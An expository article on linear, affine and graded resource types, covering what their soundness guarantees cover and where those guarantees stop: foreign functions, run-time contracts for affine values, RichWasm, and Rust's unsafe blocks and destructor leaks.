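# Resource types at the boundary with untyped code and the outside world

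## What resource types guarantee, and where the guarantee stops

A type system is a set of rules that a compiler uses to check a program before it runs. Ordinary types describe the shape of data and stop a programmer from, say, adding a number to a file name. Resource types also restrict how often the program may use a value. This is useful for values that represent something scarce outside the program, such as an open file, a coin or an allowance of money. Here, *token* means the value inside the program, and *external resource* means the thing it represents.

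Resource types go back to linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987 and in which a proof can neither copy nor discard a premise. In 1990, Philip Wadler described what the same restriction could do for programs, and Idris 2, Haskell and Rust now have some version of it. The guarantee covers only the code that the compiler checks. A compiler can establish that a program gives up its file handle exactly once, but not that the disk did anything in response.

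### A file handle

When a program opens a file, the operating system returns a handle, which the program presents each time it wants to read. In the usual interface, as Bernardy, Boespflug and colleagues (2017), in *Linear Haskell*, point out, nothing stops a program from reading a file after closing it, or from forgetting to close it. Their extension of Haskell removes both errors by changing the types of the three operations, here slightly simplified:

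```
openFile  : FilePath → IO 1 File
readLine  : File ⊸ IO 1 (File, Unrestricted ByteString)
closeFile : File ⊸ IO ω ()
```

The arrow ⊸ marks a function that consumes its argument exactly once, and `IO 1` marks an action whose result the program must also use exactly once. So `readLine` uses up the handle it receives and returns a new one with the line of text. To read a second line, the program has to pass in the new handle. `closeFile` uses up the handle and returns nothing, so no handle is left to read with. The text is unrestricted, since copying it does no harm.

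Passing the handle along manually at every step is tedious. *Linear Constraints* (Spiwack, Kiss and colleagues, 2026) lets the compiler fill in such arguments automatically and translates the result back into Linear Haskell, so the same guarantee applies.

A program must use a value of a *linear* type exactly once and a value of an *affine* type at most once. Both types prevent a program from reading a file after closing it or closing it twice, because either mistake requires a second use of the same handle. Only a linear type prevents the program from forgetting to close the file, because an affine value may go unused. How much this matters depends on the resource. A forgotten file handle keeps the file open longer than necessary, and a forgotten coin is lost money, but an unspent allowance may do no harm.

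### The arithmetic of use

A compiler enforces these rules by adding up uses. In quantitative type theory, which Conor McBride proposed and which Atkey (2018), in *Syntax and Semantics of Quantitative Type Theory*, repaired and extended, every variable carries a usage. Idris 2, which Edwin Brady described in *Idris 2* (2021), is a full programming language built on the theory, and has three usages:

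- 0: the program does not use the variable when it runs
- 1: the program uses it exactly once
- ω: no restriction

Addition combines uses in different parts of an expression, and multiplication handles uses nested inside one another:

```
0 + ρ = ρ      1 + 1 = ω      1 + ω = ω      ω + ω = ω
0 · ρ = 0      1 · ρ = ρ      ω · ω = ω
```

The sum 1 + 1 equals ω because, for a resource the program may use only once, two uses are already too many and need not be distinguished from twenty.

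The typing rule for pairs shows the arithmetic at work. Write Γ for a list of variables with their usages, and read "Γ ⊢ a : A" as "the expression a has type A and uses the variables as often as Γ records". In the form that Choudhury, Eades and colleagues (2020), in *A Graded Dependent Type System with a Usage-Aware Semantics (extended version)*, give it, leaving out some bookkeeping, the rule is:

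```
Γ₁ ⊢ a : A        Γ₂ ⊢ b : B
────────────────────────────
  Γ₁ + Γ₂ ⊢ (a, b) : A ⊗ B
```

If the lines above the bar hold, so does the line below it. A pair's usage of a variable is the sum of the usages in its two halves. Suppose a function `dup` is declared to take x with usage 1 and return the pair (x, x). Each half uses x once, so the pair uses it 1 + 1 = ω times. The declaration allows only 1, so Idris 2 rejects the function with the message "There are 2 uses of linear name x".

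Moving the copying into a helper function doesn't avoid the error either. The rule for function calls multiplies the uses of x in the argument by the number of times the function uses that argument. Passing x to a function that uses its argument freely therefore counts as ω · 1 = ω uses, and the compiler rejects the call.

A function that takes x and ignores it has a computed usage of 0 and a declared usage of 1. A compiler accepts an expression when its computed usage is at or below the declared one in a chosen ordering, so it accepts this function only if 0 ≤ 1 in that ordering. Bianchini, Dagnino and colleagues (2025), in *Don't exhaust, don't waste*, build the linear and affine systems from the same three elements, with the same sums and products. The only formal difference is whether 0 ≤ 1, which determines whether a program may drop a resource. In the affine ordering, 0 ≤ 1 ≤ ω, so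 the compiler accepts the function. In the linear ordering, 0 and 1 are both below ω but neither is below the other, so the compiler rejects it.

Forbidding loss makes programming less convenient. Bianchini and colleagues consider a function that computes the length of a list. It never uses the elements, so it fails to type-check under exact counting. They conclude that exact usage often forces a choice between severely limiting the code and giving up the count. This is a fair argument for affine types wherever losing a token does little harm.

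### A budget of 10 units

A *graded* type replaces the three usages with a finer scale. In the research language Granule, for instance, a function's type records 0 uses for a value it drops and 2 for a value it copies, as *Replicate, Reuse, Repeat* (2022) explains. With whole numbers as grades, the same pair rule adds up the uses in both halves of a program and checks the total against the variable's grade. If a variable b has grade 10, the compiler accepts a program whose halves use b 6 and 4 times, but rejects one whose halves use it 6 and 5 times, because the total is 11.

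Bianchini and colleagues also describe how such a program runs. When it takes r units from a supply of s, it leaves a remainder s′ such that r + s′ ≤ s. For example, a program with 10 units can take 6 and leave 4, since 6 + 4 ≤ 10. It can then take those 4 and leave 0. If it tries to take one more, it gets stuck, because no non-negative whole number s′ satisfies 1 + s′ ≤ 0.

The condition also allows the program to leave 3 units after the first step instead of 4, losing one unit, just as an affine type system allows a resource to go unused. If equality replaces ≤, exactly 4 units must remain. The paper's stricter rules for running a program also forbid waste, so under them the program gets stuck if any unit is left over at the end.

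So far the number counts uses of a value. An allowance of money is more naturally a single token that carries an amount, and the word *budget* from here on means such a token. Some languages, Idris 2 among them, allow numbers inside types, and there a programmer could declare, with details left out:

```
split : (1 b : Budget (m + n)) → (Budget m, Budget n)
spend : (1 b : Budget n) → Receipt
```

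`split` turns a budget of 10 into one of 6 and one of 4, and `spend` uses up each in turn. The type of `split` requires the two amounts to add up to the original. The usage 1 on `b` is equally necessary, because without it a program could split the 10 units, split the original token again, and hold 20 units from a budget of 10. The two smaller budgets must be single-use tokens for the same reason. An affine system allows the program to spend the 6 and never touch the 4, while a linear system requires it to do something explicit with the remainder, such as returning it.

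A function whose argument has usage 1 will not share that argument in future, but, as Brady notes in *Idris 2*, somebody may already have shared it. The protection therefore also depends on *minting*, which means creating a new token or adding to a budget, and which only trusted code should be able to do. If any programmer could create a `Budget 10` from nothing, the rules for splitting budgets would still hold but would give no protection. Bernardy and colleagues restrict the creation of arrays that a program updates in place. The only operation that makes a new array passes it directly to a function that must consume it exactly once, and no operation that consumes an array returns more than one pointer to it.

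### The theorem and its condition

A soundness theorem connects what the compiler checks with what happens when the program runs. The standard theorem is of little use for resource types because, as Choudhury and colleagues note, the ordinary description of a running program does not record use, so a proof about it cannot show that the usage counts are right. They therefore describe execution by giving every variable in memory an allowance, which each look-up reduces.

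Their example is a memory where x is 1 with an allowance of 3, and y stands for x + x with an allowance of 1. To evaluate x + y, the program looks up x, then y, then x twice more, and finishes with the answer 3 and both allowances at 0. If x starts with an allowance of 2 instead, the program gets stuck at the last look-up.

They then prove that a well-typed program never gets stuck in this way if the memory starts with what the program's type requires. They also prove a theorem they call conservation, which says that in every run, what remains plus what the program has consumed never exceeds what it started with plus what it added. They describe one of the equations as the "balance sheet" of a transaction between program and memory. Bianchini and colleagues extend the result to waste, and believe they are the first to prove that well-typed programs avoid type errors, exhaustion and waste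 together.

Both proofs show only that some way of keeping the count never runs out. Other ways can run out, because an unlimited supply ω can be split badly, into 1 + 1 when ω + 1 would have worked. Choudhury and colleagues show that the program computes the same answer however the supply is split, and conclude that one may as well run it without the counts. This avoids the overhead of counting at run time, but it also means that if an assumption behind the proof is false, the compiled program has no counter that would reveal the error.

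For a program with files, coins and budgets, the theorem comes to this:

A well-typed program never duplicates a token or overspends a budget, provided that every primitive behaves as its type declares.

Linear types also guarantee that a program that runs to completion never loses a token. A *primitive* is an operation whose type the compiler takes as given, such as `closeFile` or `spend`.

The compiler checks the first condition, but the second is an assumption about things outside the program. The systems in these proofs contain functions, pairs and choices between cases, but no disks or banks. A designer who adds `closeFile` also gives it a type, which guarantees only that the program gives up its handle, whatever the operating system then does. A version of `spend` that sends a payment twice has the same type as one that sends it once.

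Bernardy and colleagues therefore place their array primitives in the *trusted base*, which is everything that must behave correctly for the guarantee to hold but that the guarantee does not itself check. Linear types shrink this base, because the compiler can check library code that programmers previously had to trust. The base still includes the compiler, among other things. *Lazy Linearity for a Core Functional Language* (2025) reports that GHC, the main Haskell compiler, checks linearity in the source code but then effectively ignores it in the intermediate language it uses to optimize programs.

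The guarantee also depends on the program running to completion. Brady warns that linearity and exceptions do not combine well, since a program that catches an error must be able to determine what state the resource was in when the error occurred. His library for communicating processes assumes that no process stops early and that every message arrives. He says that a full library for distributed systems would have to account for timeouts and malformed messages.

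### Where checked code meets the rest

A *boundary* is any point where control, data or effects pass between type-checked code and something the type checker did not check. Five kinds recur:

- Foreign functions: code in another language, which the program calls through a declared type and which may, for example, keep a copy of a handle it was supposed to give up.
- Escape hatches: language features by which a programmer asserts what the compiler cannot verify, such as `unsafe` in Rust or Haskell's `unsafeFreeze`, which declares a changeable array fixed without stopping anyone from changing it.
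- External services: a bank, a server or an operating system that holds the external resource and can charge for it, close it or withdraw it while the token in the program stays the same.
- Side channels: routes by which a program reveals or consumes something that its types do not model, such as running time.
- Effects that come back as new resources: an action that uses up a token and leads, in the outside world, to a fresh supply that the accounts never recorded, as when a program spends its last 4 units on opening an account with an overdraft.

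The first two can make the program's accounting of tokens wrong, because unchecked code there can copy a token directly. With the other three, the program may account for every token correctly even though the thing a token stands for has changed.

### Balanced books and true books

This suggests separating two claims that people tend to conflate when they call a system "sound". The first is that the program's internal accounting is consistent, so no token appears twice and the parts of every budget add up to the whole. The second is that this accounting matches the outside world, so an open handle corresponds to an open file and 6 units spent in the program are 6 units spent at the bank.

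Brady's paper contains a good example of the gap, a cash machine whose state is part of its type. The operation that dispenses money accepts only a machine in a validated session, and the program can obtain one only by checking a PIN and inspecting the result. The PIN's correctness is known only at run time, but the compiler can ensure that the program inspects the result. Brady leaves the machine's inner representation undefined, and remarks that code to access and update the user's bank account would go there. If someone writes that code and forgets to debit the account, the machine dispenses money without reducing the balance, and every program that uses the machine still type-checks.

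Either claim can fail while the other holds. With the earlier budget of 10, suppose a supplier bills 7 units for a job that the program entered at 6. The program's books still balance at 6 + 4 = 10, but they are wrong, because the invoices come to 11. Now suppose instead that unchecked code copies the token for 4 units, so the program tries to spend 6 + 4 + 4 = 14. Its books no longer balance, but if the money is in a prepaid account that holds only 10, the last payment fails and actual spending stays within the budget.

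A proof about the code can settle whether a program's accounts balance, given the trusted base. Checking whether they match the actual state of a disk, a supplier or a bank requires contact with that outside party, through either a limit that the party itself enforces or a comparison of the program's figures with that party's. A gatekeeper, meaning a trusted program that checks each output of an untrusted AI model before the output can have an effect, needs both kinds of evidence if its accounts are to limit what the model does.

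## Affine values passed to code that does not check them

An affine coin is safe as long as a compiler can check every use of it. But most existing libraries are written in languages that allow copying, so a library function could store a coin and return it twice without a compiler error. Rewriting large libraries in an affine language is rarely practical, so researchers have looked for ways to pass affine values to ordinary code and still prevent a second use.

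### A wrapper with a flag

Tov and Pucella, in *Stateful Contracts for Affine Types* (2010), combine an affine language with a conventional one in the style of ML, a family of functional languages with ordinary static types. Modules in either language can call modules in the other, and the conventional type system needs no changes. When an affine value passes into conventional code, the system puts it in a wrapper with one bit of state, which records whether the value has already gone back. For a coin, in simplified notation:

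```
wrap(coin, receiver) =
  let unused = ref true in
  fun () →
    if !unused
    then (unused := false; coin)
    else blame receiver
```

Here `ref true` creates a memory cell that holds `true`, `!unused` reads the cell, and `:=` overwrites it. The wrapper is a function that returns the coin on the first call and an error on every later one. Conventional code receives the wrapper as a value of an opaque type, which it can only store, copy or pass back. The system opens the wrapper when the value returns to affine code.

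Suppose an affine module exports two functions, `withdraw`, which produces a coin, and `deposit`, which consumes one. A conventional module uses them as follows:

```
let stored     = withdraw ()
let hand_over () = stored
let first      = deposit (hand_over ())
let second     = deposit (hand_over ())
```

| Step | Flag before | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| `withdraw ()` | none | The coin leaves affine code, and the system wraps it with a flag set to true |
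| first `hand_over ()` | true | The module returns the wrapper, and no check takes place |
| first `deposit` | true | The system sets the flag to false and passes the coin to `deposit` |
| second `hand_over ()` | false | The module returns the same wrapper again, still without an error |
| second `deposit` | false | The system reports an error, and `deposit` does not run |

The conventional module can copy the wrapper any number of times because all the copies share one flag. The system counts only returns to affine code, which is enough because conventional code has no operations on the coin itself.

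The wrapper changes the flag before it releases the value. This order matters for a wrapped function, because the function might call itself through a stored copy of its wrapper while the first call is still running. If the flag changed only at the end of the first call, the second call would go through. If a program runs threads in parallel, the wrapper must also read and change the flag in one indivisible step, since otherwise two threads could both read it as true.

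The `receiver` argument is used in the error message. In this line of research, a *contract* is an agreement between two modules about a value passed between them, and the system reports which module broke it. The supplier must ensure that the value is as described, and the receiver must treat it properly. A second use is the receiver's fault, so the error names the conventional module, even though the program stops inside a call to `deposit`.

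Tov and Pucella's main example is a library for network connections. A socket is the program's end of a connection, and connecting it consumes a token that shows the socket is still in its initial state. A conventional program can keep this token and try to connect the same socket to a second server. The program passes its own type checker, but the contract stops it at the second attempt. The affine library is a thin layer over conventional socket functions. It enforces the right order of operations only, Tov and Pucella write, "provided we got this trusted kernel correct".

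The same mechanism lets affine code use conventional functions whose types are too vague. In one example, a server starts a thread for each client, and the thread runs a function that contains the token for that client's connection, which makes the function affine. The type of the conventional operation that starts threads does not specify how often the operation calls its argument, so the affine type checker rejects the program. The programmer can declare that the operation calls its argument at most once. This resembles Rust's `unsafe`, except that the system checks the declaration at run time and reports an error if the operation calls its argument again.

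Tov and Pucella prove that a well-typed mixed program, if it stops, ends either with a proper result or with an error that blames a module. This is weaker than the guarantee for purely affine code, which never attempts a second use. The mixed program may attempt one, perhaps after months of normal operation, and stop with an error, but the attempt does not affect the coin.

The technique also works when the other side has no static types. *Gradual Session Types* (2018) applies it to communication channels whose types prescribe the order of messages. Each channel enters untyped code inside a memory cell that the code can empty only once, so the code has to use the new channel returned by one `send` for the next `send`. As future work, the paper suggests having the system refill the cell with the updated channel, so that untyped code could use one name for the channel throughout, as network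 programmers usually do.

### Keeping the value on one side

A program needs no flag if its linear values never leave the linear language. *FabULous Interoperability for ML and a Linear Language* (Scherer, New and colleagues, 2017) allows only duplicable values to cross between the two languages, because ML's type system cannot enforce unique ownership.

An ML value enters linear code as a *lump*, which linear code can hold and return but not inspect. The operation `unlump` converts a lump into a linear-language value with a matching structure, and `lump` converts such a value back. For example, linear code can unlump an ML function and call it, but only with a duplicable argument, since the function may copy its argument.

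The first example is a function that reads a file and joins its lines into one string. Linear code opens the file, reads each line and then closes it, while ML code collects the lines in a list. The rest of the program can call it as an ordinary ML function from a file name to a string. If the programmer deletes the call to `close`, the program no longer type-checks, so the linear type still prevents the file from being left open by mistake here, which a run-time flag would not do.

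A linear function exported to ML must return a duplicable result. To see why, suppose the linear side could export `open` and `close` directly. An ML programmer could then write:

```
let h = open "log.txt" in (close h, close h)
```

ML's type checker allows code to use `h` twice, so linear code would receive the same handle both times. A string is a safe result because a second copy does no harm. ML code may call the exported function repeatedly, so the function must also be duplicable and therefore cannot contain a linear resource from the surrounding program.

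Memory is a partial exception. In this system a duplicable value may include memory cells, and each time linear code copies the value, the copy gets new cells with the same contents. This works because a new cell is as good as the old one. A coin cannot be copied this way, since a second coin would be new money.

The restriction lets Scherer and colleagues prove *full abstraction*, which means that if no ML program can distinguish two pieces of ML code, no program that mixes ML with linear code can either. An ML programmer can therefore replace one piece with the other without knowing anything about the linear parts of the system.

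The restriction limits what programmers can write. ML code cannot keep an open connection in a table and come back to it later, as it could with Tov and Pucella's wrappers. The file can still stay open if the ML code that collects the lines goes into an infinite loop, because the linear code then never reaches `close`.

### Paying for the flag only where a value may cross

Many affine values are never passed to ordinary code, so wrapping every one would be wasteful. Patterson, Mushtak and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Soundness for Language Interoperability*, reduce this overhead by dividing the functions in their affine language, Affi, into *dynamic* and *static* ones. Only *dynamic* functions may cross into MiniML, their ordinary language.

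Both languages compile to the same untyped target language. The compiler wraps the argument to a dynamic function in a *thunk*, a function that takes no input and returns the argument. The thunk contains a flag and fails on the second call. For a static function, the compiler emits a plain call with no flag, because the type checker has already established that the function uses its argument at most once.

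An Affi function from coins to receipts appears in MiniML with a changed type:

```
in Affi:     Coin ⊸ Receipt
in MiniML:   (unit → Coin) → Receipt
```

The type `unit → Coin` describes a thunk that yields a coin. When a MiniML function has the second type and Affi code calls it as an affine function, the conversion code passes it a thunk with a fresh flag. If the MiniML function is `fun c → (c (); c ())`, with code after the two calls to return a receipt, the first `c ()` yields the coin and the second ends the program with a conversion error.

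A dynamic function may not contain a static resource from its surroundings, because MiniML could then call the function twice and use the resource twice, with no flag to prevent it. A dynamic function may, however, take a static function as its argument, because the flag on the argument ensures that at most one call to the static function succeeds.

To prove that static values need no flags at run time, Patterson and colleagues define a second version of the target language, used only in the proof, in which every static variable has a *phantom flag*. Using the variable removes the flag, and a program that uses the variable again gets stuck. They prove that compiled, well-typed programs never get stuck in this way, and that removing the phantom flags leaves a program that runs normally in the real target language. As with Choudhury and colleagues' allowances, the running program contains nothing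 that would reveal a mistake in the proof or the compiler.

### A checker that both sides share

Another option is to check the ordinary code too, after compilation. *Linking Types for Multi-Language Software* (Patterson and Ahmed, 2017) proposes optional annotations that let an ML programmer mark where a value may come from, or go to, code in a more restrictive language. The compiler translates the annotated types into those of a common target language, so a mismatch between two components causes a type error when the programmer links them.

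The annotations also show which changes to the code are safe. For example, one function might increment a counter on every call and return the count, while another increments it only on the first call. The second call to the first function returns 2, while the second call to the other returns 1. Linear code must call the function it receives exactly once, so it gets 1 either way. A programmer can therefore safely swap one function for the other if it is marked as linear, but not otherwise.

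Patterson and Ahmed work out the details for code that changes memory and only sketch the linear case. They note that the target language would need either linear types of its own or run-time enforcement, for which they point to Tov and Pucella's contracts.

Paraskevopoulou, Fitzgibbons and colleagues (2024), in *RichWasm*, built a target language that does have linear types. It extends WebAssembly, a portable binary format to which about 40 languages compile. Their opening example has two modules that share memory. One is in a garbage-collected language, where the system frees memory automatically once the program can no longer reach it:

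```
let c = ref (ref 0)
fun stash r        = c := r; r
fun get_stashed () = !c
```

`stash` returns the reference it received but also keeps a copy in `c`. The other module manages its memory by hand. It creates a reference, passes it to `stash` and frees the reference that `stash` returns. It then calls `get_stashed` and frees that result too, which frees the same memory twice. Each module is acceptable in its own language, and the error arises only when they are combined.

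RichWasm rejects the program whichever way the compiler translates `stash`. In the natural translation, `stash` takes an unrestricted reference but the call passes a linear one, so the types do not match. If the compiler instead makes the argument linear, the call type-checks, but the body of `stash` does not because it uses `r` twice, once to store it and once to return it.

Modules that share memory need more than one pointer to the same place, so RichWasm separates pointers, which code may copy, from *capabilities*, which code needs in order to read, write or free that memory. The capability is linear for memory that a module manages by hand. Compiling RichWasm to ordinary WebAssembly removes the capabilities, so they add no run-time overhead. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues proved RichWasm type-safe in the proof assistant Coq, and wrote compilers to it from a core version of ML and from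 L³, a small language with linear capabilities.

Of the approaches described so far, only RichWasm lets a linear value pass into another language and still forbids losing it, because it allows code to ignore a value only if the value is not linear. This guarantee requires every module to go through the RichWasm checker, since an ordinary WebAssembly module can access any position in a memory it shares. Compiler writers must also preserve types throughout compilation, which Paraskevopoulou and colleagues consider easier than constructing the kind of proof that Patterson and colleagues' method requires.

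WebAssembly's Component Model avoids shared memory. According to *Write Once, Instrument Anywhere* (2026), a component cannot access another component's state, and components exchange data by copying it. Copying solves the problem for strings and lists but not for a file or a coin, because two copies of a handle still refer to one file. Paraskevopoulou and colleagues write that the Component Model relies on run-time techniques for resources and handles, so it again needs something like a flag.

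### A use that never comes

When no common checker covers the ordinary code, the boundary must rely on run-time checks. Of the two halves of "exactly once", these can enforce that a value is used at most once, but not that it is used at least once, however well the wrapper is written.

Think of a run of a program as a sequence of events, some of which are uses of a particular token. A monitor watches the events as they happen and can stop the program before the next one. It has to decide on the basis of the events so far. For "at most once" this is sufficient:

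```
step, use, step, use
                 ↑ stop here
```

The first three events break no rule. The fourth would break one, and no later event could undo the violation, so the monitor stops the program at that point, which is always correct.

A monitor that never stops a correct run cannot enforce "at least once". However many steps have passed without a use, the next event might be the use, so stopping the program could cut off a run that would have obeyed the rule. The monitor must therefore keep waiting, which means it also accepts a run in which the use never comes.

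Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) characterized which policies a monitor can enforce. The lecture slides *Science of Security Historical Perspective* state the result as a theorem that a monitor that rejects a run based only on what has happened so far enforces only *safety properties*. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, so every violation occurs at a definite point in the run. A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens. Tov and Pucella classify linearity's ban on a second use as a safety property and its requirement of some future use as a liveness property, and they give this as a reason for choosing affine types.

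The monitor's only remedy is to stop the program, which can itself cause the loss the monitor should prevent. If a program holds two linear coins and the monitor stops it for trying to spend the first one twice, the second coin goes unspent. Catching the error instead does not obviously help, because the part of the program that would have spent the second coin may be gone by then. Tov and Pucella call exceptions in linear languages an open question.

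Garbage collection gives a partial substitute. Once a program can no longer reach a token, it can never use it, so the loss is certain. Tov and Pucella suggest that the run-time system could detect this with a finalizer, which is code that runs when the garbage collector removes a value. They add that the system probably could not prevent the violation by then, but that "at worst we could file a bug report". The method also misses the case in the RichWasm example, because a token that `stash` has put in a global variable stays reachable for as long as the program runs, even if no code ever retrieves it.

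The requirement that somebody eventually uses the token has no identifiable moment of failure. Adding a deadline of 100 steps turns it into a safety property, which fails at step 100 if nobody has used the token. But a monitor that can only block actions still cannot enforce the deadline. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and a monitor can only observe the passing of time. It can detect at step 100 that the token is unused, but to respond it must be able to take actions of its own, such as closing the file.

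The end of a scope can serve the same purpose as a deadline. Instead of giving the token away, the boundary code lends it to a function for the duration of one call:

```
lend(token, body) =
  let unused = ref true in
  let answer = body (wrapper for token, with flag unused) in
  if !unused then (unused := false; reclaim token);
  answer
```

When `body` returns, the boundary code checks the flag and reclaims the token if it is unused. Setting the flag to false then also disables any copy that `body` has stored. The same clean-up must run if `body` stops with an error. If `body` never returns, the clean-up never runs, and only a deadline outside the call would help. The deadline can use the same flag, so that a late use and a reclaim cannot both succeed.

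The "at most once" guarantee therefore still holds in unchecked code, though enforcing it may cause a run-time error. "Exactly once" weakens to "at most once", with the boundary code disposing of the token itself after a certain point. That is usually enough for a file, which the boundary code can close, but a coin needs an owner to whom the boundary code can return it. If the token stands for an obligation, such as a payment the program has promised to make, reclaiming the token leaves the obligation unmet.

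## Rust: unsafe blocks, foreign functions and leaked values

Rust builds this kind of clean-up into the language. Apart from simple data such as numbers, every value has one owner. Passing a value to a function transfers ownership, and the compiler rejects any further use of the old name. At the point where the owner goes out of scope, the compiler inserts a call to the value's *destructor*, the code that frees its memory or closes its file. Rust's types are therefore affine, and the destructor normally cleans up any value that the program leaves unused.

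A program can also lend a value by creating a *reference* to it. At any moment a value has either one reference that can change it, written `&mut T`, or any number of references that can only read it, written `&T`. The compiler checks that no reference outlives the value it points to. Together these rules prevent code from freeing memory twice or reading it after it has been freed. The compiler also relies on them for optimization.

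### What an unsafe block permits

Some necessary code cannot follow these rules. A lock that several threads share, for example, has to let each of them change the same data through a reference that officially only reads. For such cases Rust has the keyword `unsafe`. Inside a block that carries it, as McCormack, Sunshine and Aldrich (2024), in *A Study of Undefined Behavior Across Foreign Function Boundaries in Rust Libraries*, explain, a programmer may do five additional things:

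- read or write through a *raw pointer*, which is a plain memory address that the compiler does not track
- call functions that carry the `unsafe` mark, including all functions in other languages
- change global variables
- read a union, a piece of memory that may hold any one of several types
- declare that a type has a property the compiler cannot check, such as being safe to send to another thread

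If code in an unsafe block breaks Rust's rules, the program has *undefined behaviour*, meaning the language places no requirements on what the compiled program does. The effects may appear in distant code that contains no unsafe block.

An unsafe block can also break a program's accounting without any undefined behaviour:

```
struct Coin { value: u32 }

let a = Coin { value: 10 };
let b = unsafe { std::ptr::read(&a) };
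deposit(a);
deposit(b);
```

`ptr::read` copies the bytes at an address and returns them as a new value. If that value is a coin stored as a number, the compiler treats the original and the copy as two coins with separate owners, and it accepts code that deposits both. A tool that looks for memory errors would not report this, because copying the bytes of a number is a legitimate memory operation.

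### What a library with unsafe code has to prove

Rust's standard library contains a lot of unsafe code. Its developers claim this code is properly encapsulated, so a program that uses the library but has no unsafe code of its own never shows undefined behaviour. In *RustBelt*, Jung, Jourdan and colleagues (2018) worked out what someone would have to prove to justify that claim.

The standard way to prove a type system sound is to show that programs built by a fixed list of typing rules cannot have undefined behavior. This method does not apply to unsafe code, which does not follow the rules. Jung and colleagues instead translate each type into a logical statement about what it means to own a value of that type. They also translate a library's interface into a logical statement, and the library is sound if its implementation satisfies that statement, even if the implementation uses unsafe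 code.

Each type also has a second statement that defines what holding a shared reference to it means. Holding `&T` gives permission to read if `T` is a number, and permission to acquire the lock and change the data inside while holding it if `T` is a lock. The logic allows this difference as long as the second statement remains true when code copies the reference, because Rust programs can copy shared references freely.

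The full proof has three parts:

1. Every typing rule is correct under the translation.
2. A complete program that satisfies its translated type never has undefined behaviour.
3. Each library with unsafe code satisfies the statement for its own interface.

Jung and colleagues proved the first two parts once, in Coq. The third part needs a separate proof for each new library, and they completed it for several important ones, including the lock `Mutex` and the reference-counted pointer `Rc`. Their proofs concern a simplified model of Rust, which leaves out traits (Rust's mechanism for shared interfaces) and simplifies how one thread's writes to memory become visible to others. Even so, studying the model led them to a previously unknown bug in Rust.

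Writing such proofs takes expert labour, though AI systems can now do part of it. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026), researchers deleted the proofs of 217 lemmas about RustBelt's verified libraries and had an AI agent write new ones, which Coq then checked. The agent proved all 217, 73% of them at the first attempt. The hardest took up to 13 retries. People had already stated the lemmas, so the experiment does not show whether an agent could decide what a new library's interface should mean.

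If `Coin` means only "a number in memory", then a function that copies coins can be proved to satisfy its interface. Ruling out such a function requires giving the type a stronger meaning, for instance that every coin has its own entry in a ledger.

### The guard that never ran

Jung and colleagues mention that some of Rust's soundness bugs involved several libraries that each seemed safe alone. The best-known case dates from 2015.

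A new thread may run for longer than the function that started it, so Rust normally forbids the thread to borrow that function's local variables. The library function `thread::scoped` lifted this restriction. It returned a guard whose destructor waited for the thread to finish:

```
fn parent() {
    let mut v = vec![1, 2, 3];
    let guard = thread::scoped(|| { v.push(4); });
}   // the guard waits for the thread, and only then does v disappear
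```

Rust's February 2015 documentation, *Struct std::thread::JoinGuard*, described this wait as "necessary to ensure memory safety" when the two threads share data on the stack, where a function keeps its local variables. The compiler checked that the guard could not outlive `v`, but nothing ensured that the guard's destructor would run.

Safe code could prevent it from running with `Rc`, a pointer that counts its own copies and destroys the object it points to when the count reaches zero:

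1. `parent` creates `v` and starts a thread that borrows it.
2. `parent` moves the guard into an object managed by an `Rc`, and stores a second copy of the `Rc` inside that same object. The count is now 2.
3. `parent` returns and gives up its own copy. The count falls to 1 and stays there, because the object still points to itself. The guard's destructor never runs, so nothing waits for the thread.
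4. The program frees `v` and reuses the memory, while the thread continues to read and write it.

None of this code needs `unsafe`. The blog post *Pre-Pooping Your Pants With Rust*, from April 2015, concluded that some part of the standard library had to be wrong, since safe code should not be able to do this. The compiler developer who reported the bug blamed `thread::scoped`. Many users were frustrated because they had understood that skipping a destructor was itself unsafe. They had good reason to think so, since Rust's function for skipping destructors, `mem::forget`, was marked `unsafe`.

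Rust's developers decided that leaking a value is safe and removed the `unsafe` mark from `mem::forget`. RFC 1066, the design document for this change, states that Rust had never guaranteed that destructors would run and that the design of `thread::scoped` had overlooked this. Banning `Rc` cycles would not have been enough to guarantee this, since known bugs could also make a program skip destructors when it stopped with an error. The current documentation of `mem::forget` adds that any program can call `process::exit`, which ends it without running destructors.

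The replacement for `thread::scoped` takes a closure, which is a function written in place. m-ou-se (2022), who opened the Rust project's tracking issue for the new version, gave an example much like this one:

```
let local_var = vec![1, 2, 3];

thread::scope(|s| {
    s.spawn(|| println!("thread 1: {:?}", local_var));
    s.spawn(|| println!("thread 2: {:?}", local_var));
});
```

`thread::scope` runs the closure and returns only after every thread that the closure started through `s` has finished. The caller has no guard to leak, because the library function itself does the waiting. This works the same way as lending a token for the duration of one call. The old version is still available as a separate package, which docs.rs' *Crate thread_scoped* describes as "inherently unsafe" if the guard can leak.

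In any affine language, a program may abandon an affine value at any point, so no safety argument can depend on the program consuming it later. Rust's guide to unsafe code has a sensible rule for this. Safe code may assume that values do not leak, since a program that leaks them is probably wrong anyway, but unsafe code may not rely on that assumption.

In practice this means putting the data into a safe state first and using the destructor only for restoration that safety doesn't depend on. For example, the standard function `Vec::drain` removes a range of elements from a list while the program iterates over them. It shortens the list before it hands out any element, and the iterator's destructor puts the remaining elements back. If the program leaks the iterator, the list ends up too short but never exposes elements that were already handed out.

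Money works the same way. If a payment token records what it has spent in its destructor, and a program leaks the token, that spending never appears in the accounts. If the program instead deducts the maximum cost in advance, and the destructor returns the unspent part, a leak wastes some of the allowance but cannot cause overspending.

### Promises about foreign code

Calls into other languages are one of the most common reasons for using `unsafe`. To call a C function, a programmer first declares it in Rust:

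```
extern "C" {
    fn inspect(order: &Order);
    fn submit(order: Box<Order>);
}
```

A `Box` is a pointer that owns what it points to, so the declaration means that `inspect` only reads the order and `submit` takes ownership of it. Rust checks every caller against these types and rejects a program that uses an order after submitting it. But both C functions receive a plain address. `inspect` could change the order, free it, or store the address and use it later. The abstract of the talk *Mind the Boundary* (2026) also states that Rust's types can express ownership at a foreign call, but that no mechanism ensures the C code respects it. Rust does not compare the declaration with the C function's definition either.

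McCormack and colleagues investigated how often this goes wrong. Rust's Miri tool interprets a program step by step and reports undefined behaviour, but it cannot follow a call into C. The researchers combined it with an interpreter for LLVM's intermediate code, which compilers can produce from both C and C++. The combined tool, MiriLLI, tracks each pointer's permissions across the boundary.

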